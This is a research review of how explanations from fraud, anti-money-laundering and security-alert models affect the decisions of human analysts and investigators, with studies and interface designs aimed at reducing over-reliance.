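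Practice alone doesn't easily explain the rise in confidence. It should have made the analysts most confident with the placebos, which came last, but their confidence fell.

The small number of frauds makes it difficult to rule out harm from explanations. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, of which the analysts caught about 37 with the score alone and about 29 with a typical explanation. By a rough calculation, the true effect of explanations could be anything from a slight improvement to a fall of about 25 percentage points in the share of fraud caught. Amarasinghe and colleagues were right not to call the fall significant, but the result doesn't show that explanations are harmless. If the fall is real, the analysts were too willing to accept fraudulent orders, which is the opposite of push-button escalation.

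Analysts caught the smallest share of fraud, about 30%, when they were shown irrelevant facts. A simple comparison suggests that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap from the score-only condition, but with many pairs of conditions to compare, one may well look unusual by chance. The irrelevant facts may have distracted analysts from the order itself, or the analysts may have been tired by then.

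The effect on escalation is also uncertain. The analysts escalated 2.9% of orders with the three real explanations combined, compared with 2.2% with the score alone. The data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a doubling of the rate. We can conclude only that explanations did not lead these three analysts to escalate a large share of orders.

### Replacing the analysts with models

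Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried to simulate one using the merchant's data. They trained random forests to predict fraud from the information the analysts had seen: the order data, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. They trained each version on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 orders from the matching condition of the human experiment.

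No explanation significantly improved the predictions. The simulated PDR was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without an explanation, with wide margins of error. Martin and colleagues see this match with the human result as early evidence that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people.

But the match is weak evidence about how people behave. Explanations add no new facts about the buyer, so we would expect them to help little when a method already has the order data. The simulations were also no better than the merchant's original score at predicting individual analysts' decisions. A random forest can show whether a list contains useful information, but it doesn't reproduce analysts' overconfidence, their worry about blame or their tendency to skip the order history when the list looks convincing. Simulations therefore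 can't replace human experiments on push-button risk.

Martin and colleagues also calculated how the merchant's original model would have performed on the orders in each condition. Its PDR would have been 16.4% on the LIME orders and 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter orders. The analysts' relatively poor result with LIME may therefore have come from harder orders instead of worse explanations.

The researchers then removed the order data from the simulation, leaving only the score and the explanation. PDR barely changed with TreeInterpreter and rose slightly with SHAP. The researchers suggest that a merchant might save time by showing analysts only the six listed features instead of all 112, if a test with people supported this. That would be risky for independent review, because an analyst who sees only the features the model weighted most heavily has little chance of noticing something the model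 missed.

### Studies with working investigators since 2025

Researchers have since studied investigators in other fields, but they asked different questions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences committed by the same person. The software ranked 20 past crimes by how likely they were to be linked to a new one, and showed how much each of five features, such as distance and similarity of behaviour, contributed. The researchers tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks over 16 sessions.

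The analysts looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they used to find the case in other databases. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate table of the offender's behaviour at least ten times. One analyst kept this table open for 47 minutes in the first session and for 11 seconds in the third. The analysts also noticed that one of the software's charts displayed incorrect data, which they would have missed if they had accepted everything on the screen. This is good evidence that experienced analysts can check AI output independently. But these analysts volunteered for the study and knew that researchers were watching them. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers did not report how often the analysts linked crimes correctly.

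*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 computer security analysts and 12 graduate students, who classified 65–82% of simulated alerts correctly, depending on the kind of explanation. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations were better than none. Banks have also begun to use newer formats. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. The developers added written summaries after analysts complained that SHAP charts took too long to interpret. The analysts reported forming a first hypothesis faster, but their reports don't show whether they investigated it less thoroughly.

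The closest successor to the merchant experiments is a much larger trial by Bono (2025), reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. It tested a product of his employer, Microsoft. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written justification. The control group had no AI. The third group received the emails the agent judged malicious first, but did not know this.

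Bono deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email that the agent supposedly judged malicious and one malicious email that it supposedly judged harmless. Analysts who saw the verdicts misclassified the harmless email as malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. But they missed 46% of the malicious emails labelled harmless, compared with 17% in the control group.

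Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. However, each analyst saw only one such email, so the true increase could be as large as 25 percentage points. The evidence that analysts over-trust harmless verdicts is much stronger, although the order of the emails may have contributed to this result. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the mislabelled threat among a long run of harmless emails, whereas the control group saw all the emails in random order. The trial also can't separate the effects of the verdict and its justification, because no group saw the verdict alone.

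Microsoft's product closes emails without human review when the agent judges them harmless, and Bono argues that this is sensible because analysts would mostly agree with the agent. But the control group, which did not see the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the threats that the agent had supposedly missed, so a company could instead hide the verdicts from its reviewers. This would also lead to more false alarms, since the control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly, compared with 14% among analysts who saw the verdicts.

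## What investigators and supervisors report from practice

Bono's results suggest that a company might do better to hide an AI's verdict from the people who review its alerts. Staff at the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied had already disagreed about a similar choice. Gerlings joined the project's meetings, followed its emails and chat messages, and held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021. She interviewed developers, model validators and risk managers as well as investigators, so only some of the interviews describe what it is like to review an alert.

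### A grade without reasons

In one of the bank's two trials, investigators handled every alert themselves and were shown a grade of low, medium or high, with no list of indicators or other explanation. One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but said knowing the grades "influences me quite a bit", and took an alert more seriously if its grade was high. A colleague thought a grade might help some people decide, but might also bias their decision.

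The interviews therefore don't directly support the worry about long lists of indicators, but they do suggest that even a single word can influence an investigator.

The investigators may also have misread that word. The model scores how unusual an alert is, and an unusual alert is not necessarily suspicious. Three large cash deposits in nine days are unusual for a phone-repair shop whether the owner is laundering money or doing well at a weekend market. A capacity planner, one of the senior staff who distribute alerts among investigators, did not know what the scores meant and could not recall any documentation. A planner also worried that investigators would waste time wondering why an alert had scored so high.

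Gerlings and Constantiou reasonably infer that investigators' effort depends on the score, but they don't report how long investigators spent on each alert or how many records they opened. None of the investigators they quote admits to working less on low-scored alerts. Some difference in effort would also be sensible if the score is informative.

The paper proposes that the bank either hide the score from investigators or replace it with a more informative explanation, such as one from LIME. Investigators and planners both wanted to know more about the scores, and Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that explanations in familiar terms may reduce bias. But no investigator in the study used such an explanation. The fraud analysts at the online merchant felt better informed when they had explanations, but their decisions did not improve. An investigator who is already inclined to escalate because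 of the word "high" might become more inclined to do so after reading five reasons for it.

Hiding the score would disadvantage planners. When one planner heard that an update might remove it, they said, "Don't take it away". This planner did not decide any alerts, but used the scores to send them out in order, starting with those most likely to end in a report. The bank could therefore show the score to planners and hide it from investigators. But if the highest-scoring alerts always came first, investigators might learn to treat an alert's place in the queue as a sign of its score.

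### Who has to answer for the decision

The two trials also differed in who was responsible for closed alerts. When the software closed alerts, its developers and data scientists were liable. A data scientist said that the bank meant the model to be invisible to investigators, and that it didn't really matter whether they understood it. When the bank showed investigators the grade instead, they became liable again for closing alerts, even though nobody had explained the grade that influenced their decisions.

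This could encourage defensive escalation, but Gerlings and Constantiou don't report whether escalations rose. They found that investigators and planners showed no distrust of the model, which is unusual in research on explainable AI and not entirely reassuring here.

Automatic closing caused a different problem because the software left only a score, whereas investigators write a comment explaining why they closed an alert. Case investigators sometimes had to reopen the automatically closed alerts, and auditors could ask about any of them. A planner said auditors care about all the reasoning behind what the bank did with an alert. One data scientist doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and left others open.

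Another comment from the data scientists suggests that auditors and investigators have conflicting needs. The team had an explanation that would satisfy an auditor but would not have been useful to investigators. One investigator wanted to know where a customer lives, her usual pattern and which stores she visits, but suspected that the model looked only at transactions.

For *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 13 supervisors (the regulators who monitor whether banks follow the rules) and 6 banking professionals, using scenarios about detecting financial crime. From the workshops and an analysis of banks' legal obligations, they identified the obligations that conflict with models whose workings are hard to see. They then derived seven needs that supervisors have when a bank must justify its model, and discussed how explanations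 can serve as reliable evidence for that justification. Turksen and colleagues examined the barriers that keep banking supervisors from trusting AI.

Both studies concern supervisors' confidence in the software. A bank could justify its software and still employ investigators who approve whatever it flags. A supervisor who finds the phone-repair shop's six contributions copied into a case note still has to ask what the investigator examined beyond the model's inputs. Workshops with supervisors can show what they want from an explanation, but not how it affects the investigator who reads it first.

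### Over-reliance and missed attacks

People in computer security worry about over-reliance too, but mostly because it could lead them to miss an attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security team members who had used large language models, from 17 organisations mostly in Western Europe. The researchers gave each participant a list of five risks and asked how likely and serious each one was. Over-reliance received the highest ratings in almost every interview, ahead of hallucination, in which a model produces false information.

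The two risks are connected because a false statement is most harmful when someone believes it. One engineer argued that over-reliance would no longer matter if models never made errors. Participants mainly feared that an analyst would believe a model that wrongly classified an attack as harmless, whereas the traditional complaint in their field had been false alarms.

A majority therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does much more harm than a wasted review, but it depends on people continuing to check. A manager in the same study warned that people might skip one review because the model has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed the change. If a bank tuned its model to flag generously and its investigators had this habit, the result would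 be push-button escalation.

The participants mostly attributed over-reliance to people and their working conditions, including inexperience, habit, growing trust, time pressure and fatigue. They also said analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. At the European bank, showing investigators the grade made them more liable for their decisions, so people may feel less responsible even when their legal responsibility is greater.

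Participants gave only one cause that directly concerned explanations, which was that a language model can produce a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion. None of them cited the number of reasons on the screen as a cause. Many wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources to check its conclusions. Others doubted that this would help. An analyst said that the sources a model cites are not always reliable, and an engineer warned that a model's argument can be persuasive even when its conclusion is wrong.

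A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. These admissions carry some weight because, as Thurner and colleagues note, people may have exaggerated how carefully they check, but the admissions don't show how often people skip checks. Only seven of the 25 participants were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them, so much of the testimony about over-reliance concerns other people's behaviour. The ranking of risks also depends on the researchers' list, and the researchers acknowledge that presenting the risks may have made them more prominent in participants' minds.

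### Whether analysts closed tickets on an assistant's word

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) collected records of what security analysts at a large university did with an AI assistant's advice on real decisions. The researchers built the assistant for the university's security team, and two of them worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. An analyst gives the assistant a ticket, the team's record of an alert. The assistant searches the team's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with its evidence, a verdict and a recommendation. It can't close the ticket or change anything on the network.

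Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets. Three of them handled 100 of these. The analysts reused at least part of the draft text on 91% of the tickets, but their verdict matched the assistant's on only 67%, and they kept its recommendation on 69%. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how each kind of verdict fared:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
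|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts' edits were the opposite of push-button escalation. They changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less suspicious one. They also deleted the assistant's recommended action on 34 tickets and never added an action of their own.

Some of the changes depended on information the assistant did not have. Fifteen of the 26 tickets that moved from uncertain to benign came from the same rule, which looks for connections to a service that makes private computers reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections. In another case, the assistant mistook an example of malware in the alert's reference material for malware on the computer under investigation, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

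The top row of the table, where the analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, is harder to interpret. They may have checked each verdict and found it correct, which would be unsurprising when most alerts are false. Or they may have accepted the verdicts too easily, as the analysts in Microsoft's trial did when the AI classified a malicious email as harmless. Banstola and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because the analysts read the assistant's reasoning before deciding and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. For the same reason, we can't be sure the analysts were right each time they overruled a malicious verdict. The researchers think six of the seven outright disagreements could reasonably have been decided either way.

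The analysts sent the assistant a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On the rest, they started the investigation, waited, and then either used the draft or did not. They filed 35 drafts with the text unchanged and wrote 10 reports from scratch. Copying accurate text is harmless in itself, since an analyst gains nothing by retyping search results.

Deleting the assistant's statements of uncertainty is more worrying, and analysts did this on 26 tickets before filing the report. The analyst may have had good grounds for being sure, such as knowing about the students' connections. But unless the report includes those grounds, a later reader sees a firm conclusion and can't tell that the software's assessment was uncertain. A bank's auditor who read such a report would have no reason to look at the case again.

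### What people count as checking

The university's analysts were initially unwilling to use the assistant, even when its facts were right. It reported its search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. At the end of May, the researchers made the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The team used the assistant on almost none of its tickets in the first four weeks and on 48% in the last four. The researchers made other changes in that period, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

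A screenshot is good evidence that the assistant did not invent a search result, but it doesn't show that the assistant searched in the right places. This matters because people can become surer of a wrong conclusion by confirming the facts behind it, as the freelancers who researched an AI's answers seem to have done. In the phone-repair case, an investigator could easily overlook that the screenshots wouldn't include the sales records.

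Some analysts did look further. They added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, and on 12 they filled in facts about a device, user or message that the assistant's searches had failed to find. Banstola and colleagues also report that one analyst asked where a web address had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it. They take this as a sign of vigilance, but it was the only such invention they identified in the 108 tickets, so it shows little about how reliably analysts catch them.

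The eye-tracking by Woodhams and colleagues at the UK's National Crime Agency also shows which parts of an explanation analysts read. The analysts looked at all five features behind the software's ranking of past crimes, but they looked more at geographical distance and the similarity of the offender's behaviour than at the other three. These two features contribute heavily to the software's scores, but they are also the ones analysts know best from their ordinary work. The eye-tracking therefore can't show whether the display or their training directed their attention.

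The analysts seem to have done more than follow the ranking. Partway down the list they stopped looking at the probabilities, but they still inspected distance and behaviour for some of the lower-ranked crimes. However, the display also seems to have steered them. One participant liked how the bars made high-probability crimes "jump out", and in another comment, a participant praised the colours for drawing attention to key information. The same display would also draw attention to a crime that was wrongly given a high probability.

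The analysts also used a separate table of offenders' behaviour that did not depend on the AI's predictions. They opened it 279 times, and on 260 of those occasions they compared the new offence with a single past crime. To link two crimes, an analyst needs to find that the offender behaved similarly in both and that other offenders rarely behave that way. Comparing one pair can show that the behaviour is similar but not that it is rare, much as a list of indicators doesn't show how many honest customers share them. The analysts may have checked for rarity in the other databases they consulted, which the eye-tracker did not record.

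These sessions show no clear sign of the gradual loss of care that the security manager predicted. The average time the table stayed open each time fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.6 in the third, but Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity and to the greater complexity of the first case. Among the four analysts who completed all three sessions, total time with the table open rose from 6 to 21 minutes for one and from 78 to 89 for another, and fell for the other two.

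The study could not test what analysts do when the software is entirely wrong, because the researchers chose cases in which at least one of the 20 listed crimes was linked to the new offence. They did not tell the analysts this, but an analyst who assumed the list contained a link would have been right every time. A harder test would include lists with no linked crime, where an analyst who picks the best match even if it is weak would make a mistake.

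Analysts in both places wanted to tailor what they saw. Three of the crime analysts asked for a way to hide behaviours that did not interest them. At the university, analysts could rewrite the assistant's instructions to suit their own routines. After they did, the median ticket kept 98% of the draft's text, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues argue that this adaptation makes analysts more comfortable trusting the assistant. It may also make their blind spots harder to notice. If an investigator who never asks for sales records writes the assistant's instructions, the assistant won't ask for them either, and its draft will look complete to her.

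### How much people know about their own reliance

The bank investigator who said that the grade "influences me quite a bit" was describing a real effect, but we can't tell from the remark how large it was. Suppose this investigator escalates 8% of the honest customers whose alerts have a high grade. Without the grade, the figure might have been 7% or 3%, and "quite a bit" could fairly describe either change. The grade might also have made the investigator read the file more carefully without changing any decisions.

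People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. One of the university's analysts said the assistant saved 10 minutes per ticket. Before using it, this analyst had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. With the assistant, the analyst's median ticket took 20.6 minutes. The claim could still be true, because the recorded time includes interruptions and the tickets may have been complex ones. But since it is this hard to confirm people's impressions of the time they save, their impressions of how independently they think deserve even more caution.

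Errors in self-reports could go in either direction. Investigators who know that the grade affects them may try to correct for it and may overcorrect, while those who believe they ignore it have no reason to try. Another of the university's analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant), and added that it left more time to investigate tickets in depth. Someone could depend heavily on a tool and still investigate more thoroughly because of it.

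The people in these studies may not be typical either. The crime analysts volunteered. The university's managers allowed only experienced analysts to use the assistant, and those analysts chose which tickets to give it. Banstola and colleagues point out that the assistant had no official approval and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful. An investigator whose employer has approved a tool and expects her to clear forty alerts a day has less reason and less time to doubt it. The European bank could have measured the grade's effect on its own staff by hiding it on a random half of the alerts and comparing how long investigators spent, which records they opened and what they escalated.

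## Explanation designs meant to reduce the bias

If the European bank hid the grade, its investigators would still need to know where to look in an account with thousands of transactions. Five designs are meant to keep the part of an explanation that shows them where to look and remove what misleads them. The table lists the mistake each design targets and the kind of evidence that studies from 2025 and 2026 provide. The fifth design combines two tools, which have separate rows.

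| Design | Mistake it targets | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer indicators, grouped by fact | Counting one fact several times | 13 people, nearly all new to the task |
| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Considering only the suspicious explanation | 450 members of the public |
| Judgement before disclosure | Starting from the software's answer | Indirect evidence from people |
| Links from each claim to its record | Accepting claims because checking is slow | 208 members of the public |
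| Calibrated uncertainty | Reading the score as the chance of guilt | Mainly simulation |
| Counterfactual checks | Believing reasons that did not affect the verdict | Mainly model benchmarks |

None of these studies tested bank investigators.

### Fewer indicators, grouped by the underlying fact

The five lines that raise the phone-repair owner's score overlap, so an investigator who counts them separately will overrate the evidence against her. Because SHAP contributions add up, a designer can merge related lines without changing the score:

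| Risk score: 81 of 100 (average alert: 22) | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Cash: 3 deposits just under $10,000 in 9 days, which also raised the monthly total | +45 |
| Transfers: most of the money went to a new recipient within 24 hours | +18 |
| Account open for 6 years | −4 |

The software has no information about the weekend market or the new wholesaler, so it can group only facts that are connected in the bank's data.

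*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that selects information for people who review computer-security alerts. The researchers sorted 83 measurements of network traffic into a basic set and nine groups, such as packet counts and timing. The tool learns from past investigations which groups are worth showing for a given alert. Because records of real investigations are scarce, they trained it on simulated analysts, programs that requested information and then classified alerts.

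They then tried the tool on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts with all the measurements, four with only the selected ones, and four with the freedom to switch between the two. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| What participants saw | Correct answers, out of 52 | False alarms recognised, out of 13 | Average time per alert |
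|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 34 | 0 | 187 s |
| Selected measurements only | 45 | 7 | 142 s |
| Free to switch | 34 | 0 | 183 s |

Accuracy rose from 65% to 87% with the shorter display, and seven of the eleven extra correct answers came from people recognising a false alarm that nobody recognised with the full display. A bank worried about needless escalation would welcome that result, but each person saw only one such false alarm per condition. The shorter display also contained different evidence, because Singh and colleagues calculated the explanations with a separate classifier for each combination of measurements, so better evidence could account for some of the improvement. The poor result when people could switch is also hard to interpret, because everyone did that part last and may have been tired.

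The tool also made simulated analysts more accurate, though they abandoned a correct decision about 15 times after taking its suggestions. In 11 of those cases, they reclassified harmless traffic as an attack. These results come entirely from software, so they don't show whether a person would find a shorter list more or less persuasive.

People might well find a single line worth +45 more persuasive than three smaller ones, because it looks more impressive and simpler explanations tend to be easier to believe. In the apartment-price experiments, the number of facts in the model had no clear effect on whether people caught its error. A short list can also hide the detail that would have cleared the customer. Letting investigators expand each line would reduce this problem, but they could then count the lines again.

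### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

A grouped list still offers only one explanation for the deposits, that the owner is laundering money. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as decision support that presents competing hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. Ordinary explainable AI gives an answer and then justifies it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that this can lead people to accept the answer without question or reject it outright.

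For the phone-repair shop, the score would disappear and the screen might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is hiding the source of the cash | 3 deposits just under $10,000; money sent on within a day | Account open for 6 years | Who owns the recipient account |
| The shop has grown | Cash at 3.4 times its usual level; outgoing payments rose with it | Every large deposit fell just below the limit | Whether sales records match |

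Giving the investigator an innocent explanation to test goes further than restoring the negative contributions that some banks hide. Someone has to supply that explanation, because a model that scores transactions doesn't generate hypotheses. The bank also can't remove the recommendation completely, since the investigator knows the software flagged the case.

Yin and colleagues propose building such systems on computational argumentation, in which software represents a dispute as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. If the investigator learned that the recipient was a parts wholesaler, she could add that fact, and the software would reassess each hypothesis. Their paper doesn't test the idea on people.

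Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a two-sided display. They asked 450 members of the public to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose which provision of German law each post broke. Everyone saw 12 posts, two of them illegal. One group had no AI, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. The AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. For the post it got wrong, the two-sided display still gave the wrong provision the stronger arguments, so people could not find the right one just by picking the best-supported option.

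| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |
| Severe action when the AI's provision was too broad | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The large gain when the AI was wrong was statistically significant. It was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one and much smaller when the suggestion was irrelevant, which people tended to notice anyway. The difference in time was borderline significant, and the other two were not significant.

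If both accuracy figures are correct, the two-sided display produces more correct answers overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Bank alert software is wrong far more often than that. But the 14% comes from a task in which people chose among several legal provisions, and deciding whether one customer is suspicious may be different.

The experiment gives no sign that two-sided evidence would reduce escalation. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, people with the two-sided display were at least as likely to choose a severe action, such as removing the post. Their justifications for their reports were also no better. The researchers excluded 39 of the 489 people they recruited, either for technical problems or for reporting harmless posts, so the study provides little evidence about needless reports.

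Other experiments are broadly consistent with the gain in accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong but didn't clearly help overall. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation kept a stable threshold.

One objection to two-sided screens is that they can suggest a false balance. An investigator who sees three arguments on each side may conclude that laundering and innocence are equally likely. But even if the evidence did balance, its combined likelihood ratio would be 1, so the probability should stay where it started, at 5% in the example queue. Treating the two as equally likely would lead her to escalate far too many honest customers. False balance could also keep her from escalating an obvious launderer, because a column of weak innocent explanations would make a strong case look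 doubtful.

Designers can answer much of this objection by putting the base rate at the top of the screen, showing how many honest customers share each fact, and leaving a column empty when there is nothing to put in it. Sekwenz and colleagues did not give every provision equally full arguments, so their result does not depend on artificial balance. The extra reading is harder to avoid, and at 32 seconds an alert it would add about nine hours to the review of 1,000 alerts. If a language model wrote the innocent explanations, someone would also have to check them.

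### Judgement before disclosure

Even a balanced screen can influence an investigator before she has formed her own view. The bank could instead show her the records and ask for her judgement before revealing the software's output.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", their term for interface features that make people think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong recommendations with these features than when they were simply shown the recommendation and an explanation. However, people rated the most effective features worst, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

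Forensic scientists arrived at a similar procedure because of evidence that context can change an expert's conclusion. In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had declared a match years before, and told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The experiment was tiny and the suggestion unusually strong, but the participants were professionals working with familiar material. Dror and others later proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and must record any later changes.

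For the phone-repair alert, the sequence might be:

1. The investigator sees the account history with the nine days marked, but no score, contributions or colours.
2. She records how likely laundering seems and which further record could change her mind.
3. She sees the contributions and the score.
4. She makes a final decision and gives a reason for any change.

Marking the nine days saves her from searching six years of transactions. It also shows that the deposits triggered the alert, but deposits trigger every alert from that rule.

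*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of working with an AI. People performed best when they made a preliminary decision first. In both of Recchia and colleagues' more recent studies, however, everyone gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, yet they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Since nobody skipped this step, the studies can't show whether people would have done worse without it.

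Withholding the output entirely can increase false alarms. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who did not see the AI's verdicts raised more false alarms, though they also caught more of the threats the AI had mislabelled. Revealing the output after a first judgement might let investigators correct some of those false alarms, provided they are willing to change their minds.

People who make a first guess before seeing the AI's advice may be unwilling to revise it, because the guess can become an anchor. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying recommendations may lead people to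 rely on AI too little, especially experienced analysts who already distrust it.

A bank could weaken the anchor by asking investigators for a probability and a missing record it depends on, instead of a verdict. An investigator who has written "10%, depending on sales records" has less to defend than one who has written "close". Dror's rule about documenting changes could help or hurt, because it discourages investigators from silently adopting the software's answer but also makes changing their minds more work.

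The other common objection is that a compulsory first judgement takes time and annoys people. An extra minute on each of 40 alerts would take 40 minutes of an investigator's day. The bank could require the step only for a sample of alerts, but it would have to choose them at random. If it chose only high-scoring alerts, the extra step would reveal that the score was high.

Annoyance alone is weak evidence against a design. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to decide whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four plates it considered similar. People noticed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates, but they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients. A bank that chose the screen its staff liked best could therefore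 choose the less effective one. The bank would still have to take annoyance seriously, because an irritated investigator can type the same first judgement on every alert.

### Links that make checking cheap

An investigator who wants to check the software's claims may give up if each record is in a different system. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Larger rewards for being right also reduced over-reliance.

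Suppose an investigator reviewing an alert thinks there is a 20% chance that a check will change her decision, and that avoiding a mistake is worth ten minutes of her time. The check is then worth two minutes to her, so she will skip a search that takes five minutes but follow a link that takes twenty seconds. However, if she loses nothing by escalating an honest customer, she has no incentive to follow even a quick link to protect that customer.

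On the phone-repair screen, the line about cash deposits would open the three entries within the whole month's transactions. The line about monthly cash would open a chart of earlier years, where a seasonal rise would be visible. The line about the recipient would open the bank's information on that account. These links mostly confirm facts that were probably already correct, so the most useful link might be one labeled "No sales records on file" that lets her request them.

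*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people use evidence that is close at hand. Its 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims, with an AI's verdict on each and two source documents they could open on the same screen. They could use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research, a choice similar to an investigator's between accepting an alert's verdict and investigating further. The AI was wrong about half the claims. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty.

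| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

All but three participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, 10–28% of people clicked the links. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people are much more likely to open records when they're on the same screen.

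Explanations made people check less, as those who worry about push-button decisions would predict, because a written summary can take the place of the record. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Participants who skipped a document may have learned enough from the explanation and the other document. An investigator's file is much longer than two documents, so the explanation is more likely to omit something that matters.

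People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, so those who most need links may benefit least from them. Some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. An investigator could similarly take "3.4 times the six-month average" as a sign of careful analysis without asking whether those six months were typical.

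The researchers' pilot study also suggests that the wording of the question matters. In the first three sessions, they asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted people to pay attention to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction and added a five-minute limit. A bank with the opposite aim could ask investigators "What explains these deposits?" instead of "Do you agree with this alert?" Three sessions are weak evidence, but this change would be easy to make.

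A link helps only if it leads to a record that supports the claim. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model recommends what to do with money laundering alerts and must cite a record for every claim. On synthetic alerts, 98% of its citations pointed to records that existed, compared with 62% when the model was not given any records. But only 88% of its sentences cited a record that contained the names or figures they mentioned, so an investigator who trusted every link would be wrong about roughly one sentence in eight. These figures come from automatic tests of the model, and no investigator used the system.

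Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue more generally that experts should check an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. For alerts, this would favour links to sales records and company registers over links to the transactions the model already scored. Those outside records are the most expensive to connect, and some are available only if the customer provides them.

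### Calibrated uncertainty

The phone-repair owner's score of 81 is not a percentage, although it looks like one. A calibrated display would convert it into a frequency based on past alerts, such as "Of 100 past alerts with similar scores, 14 ended in a SAR." An investigator who had read the score as an 81% chance of laundering would be much less alarmed. The bank would have to calibrate the display against SARs, because it seldom learns who was guilty.

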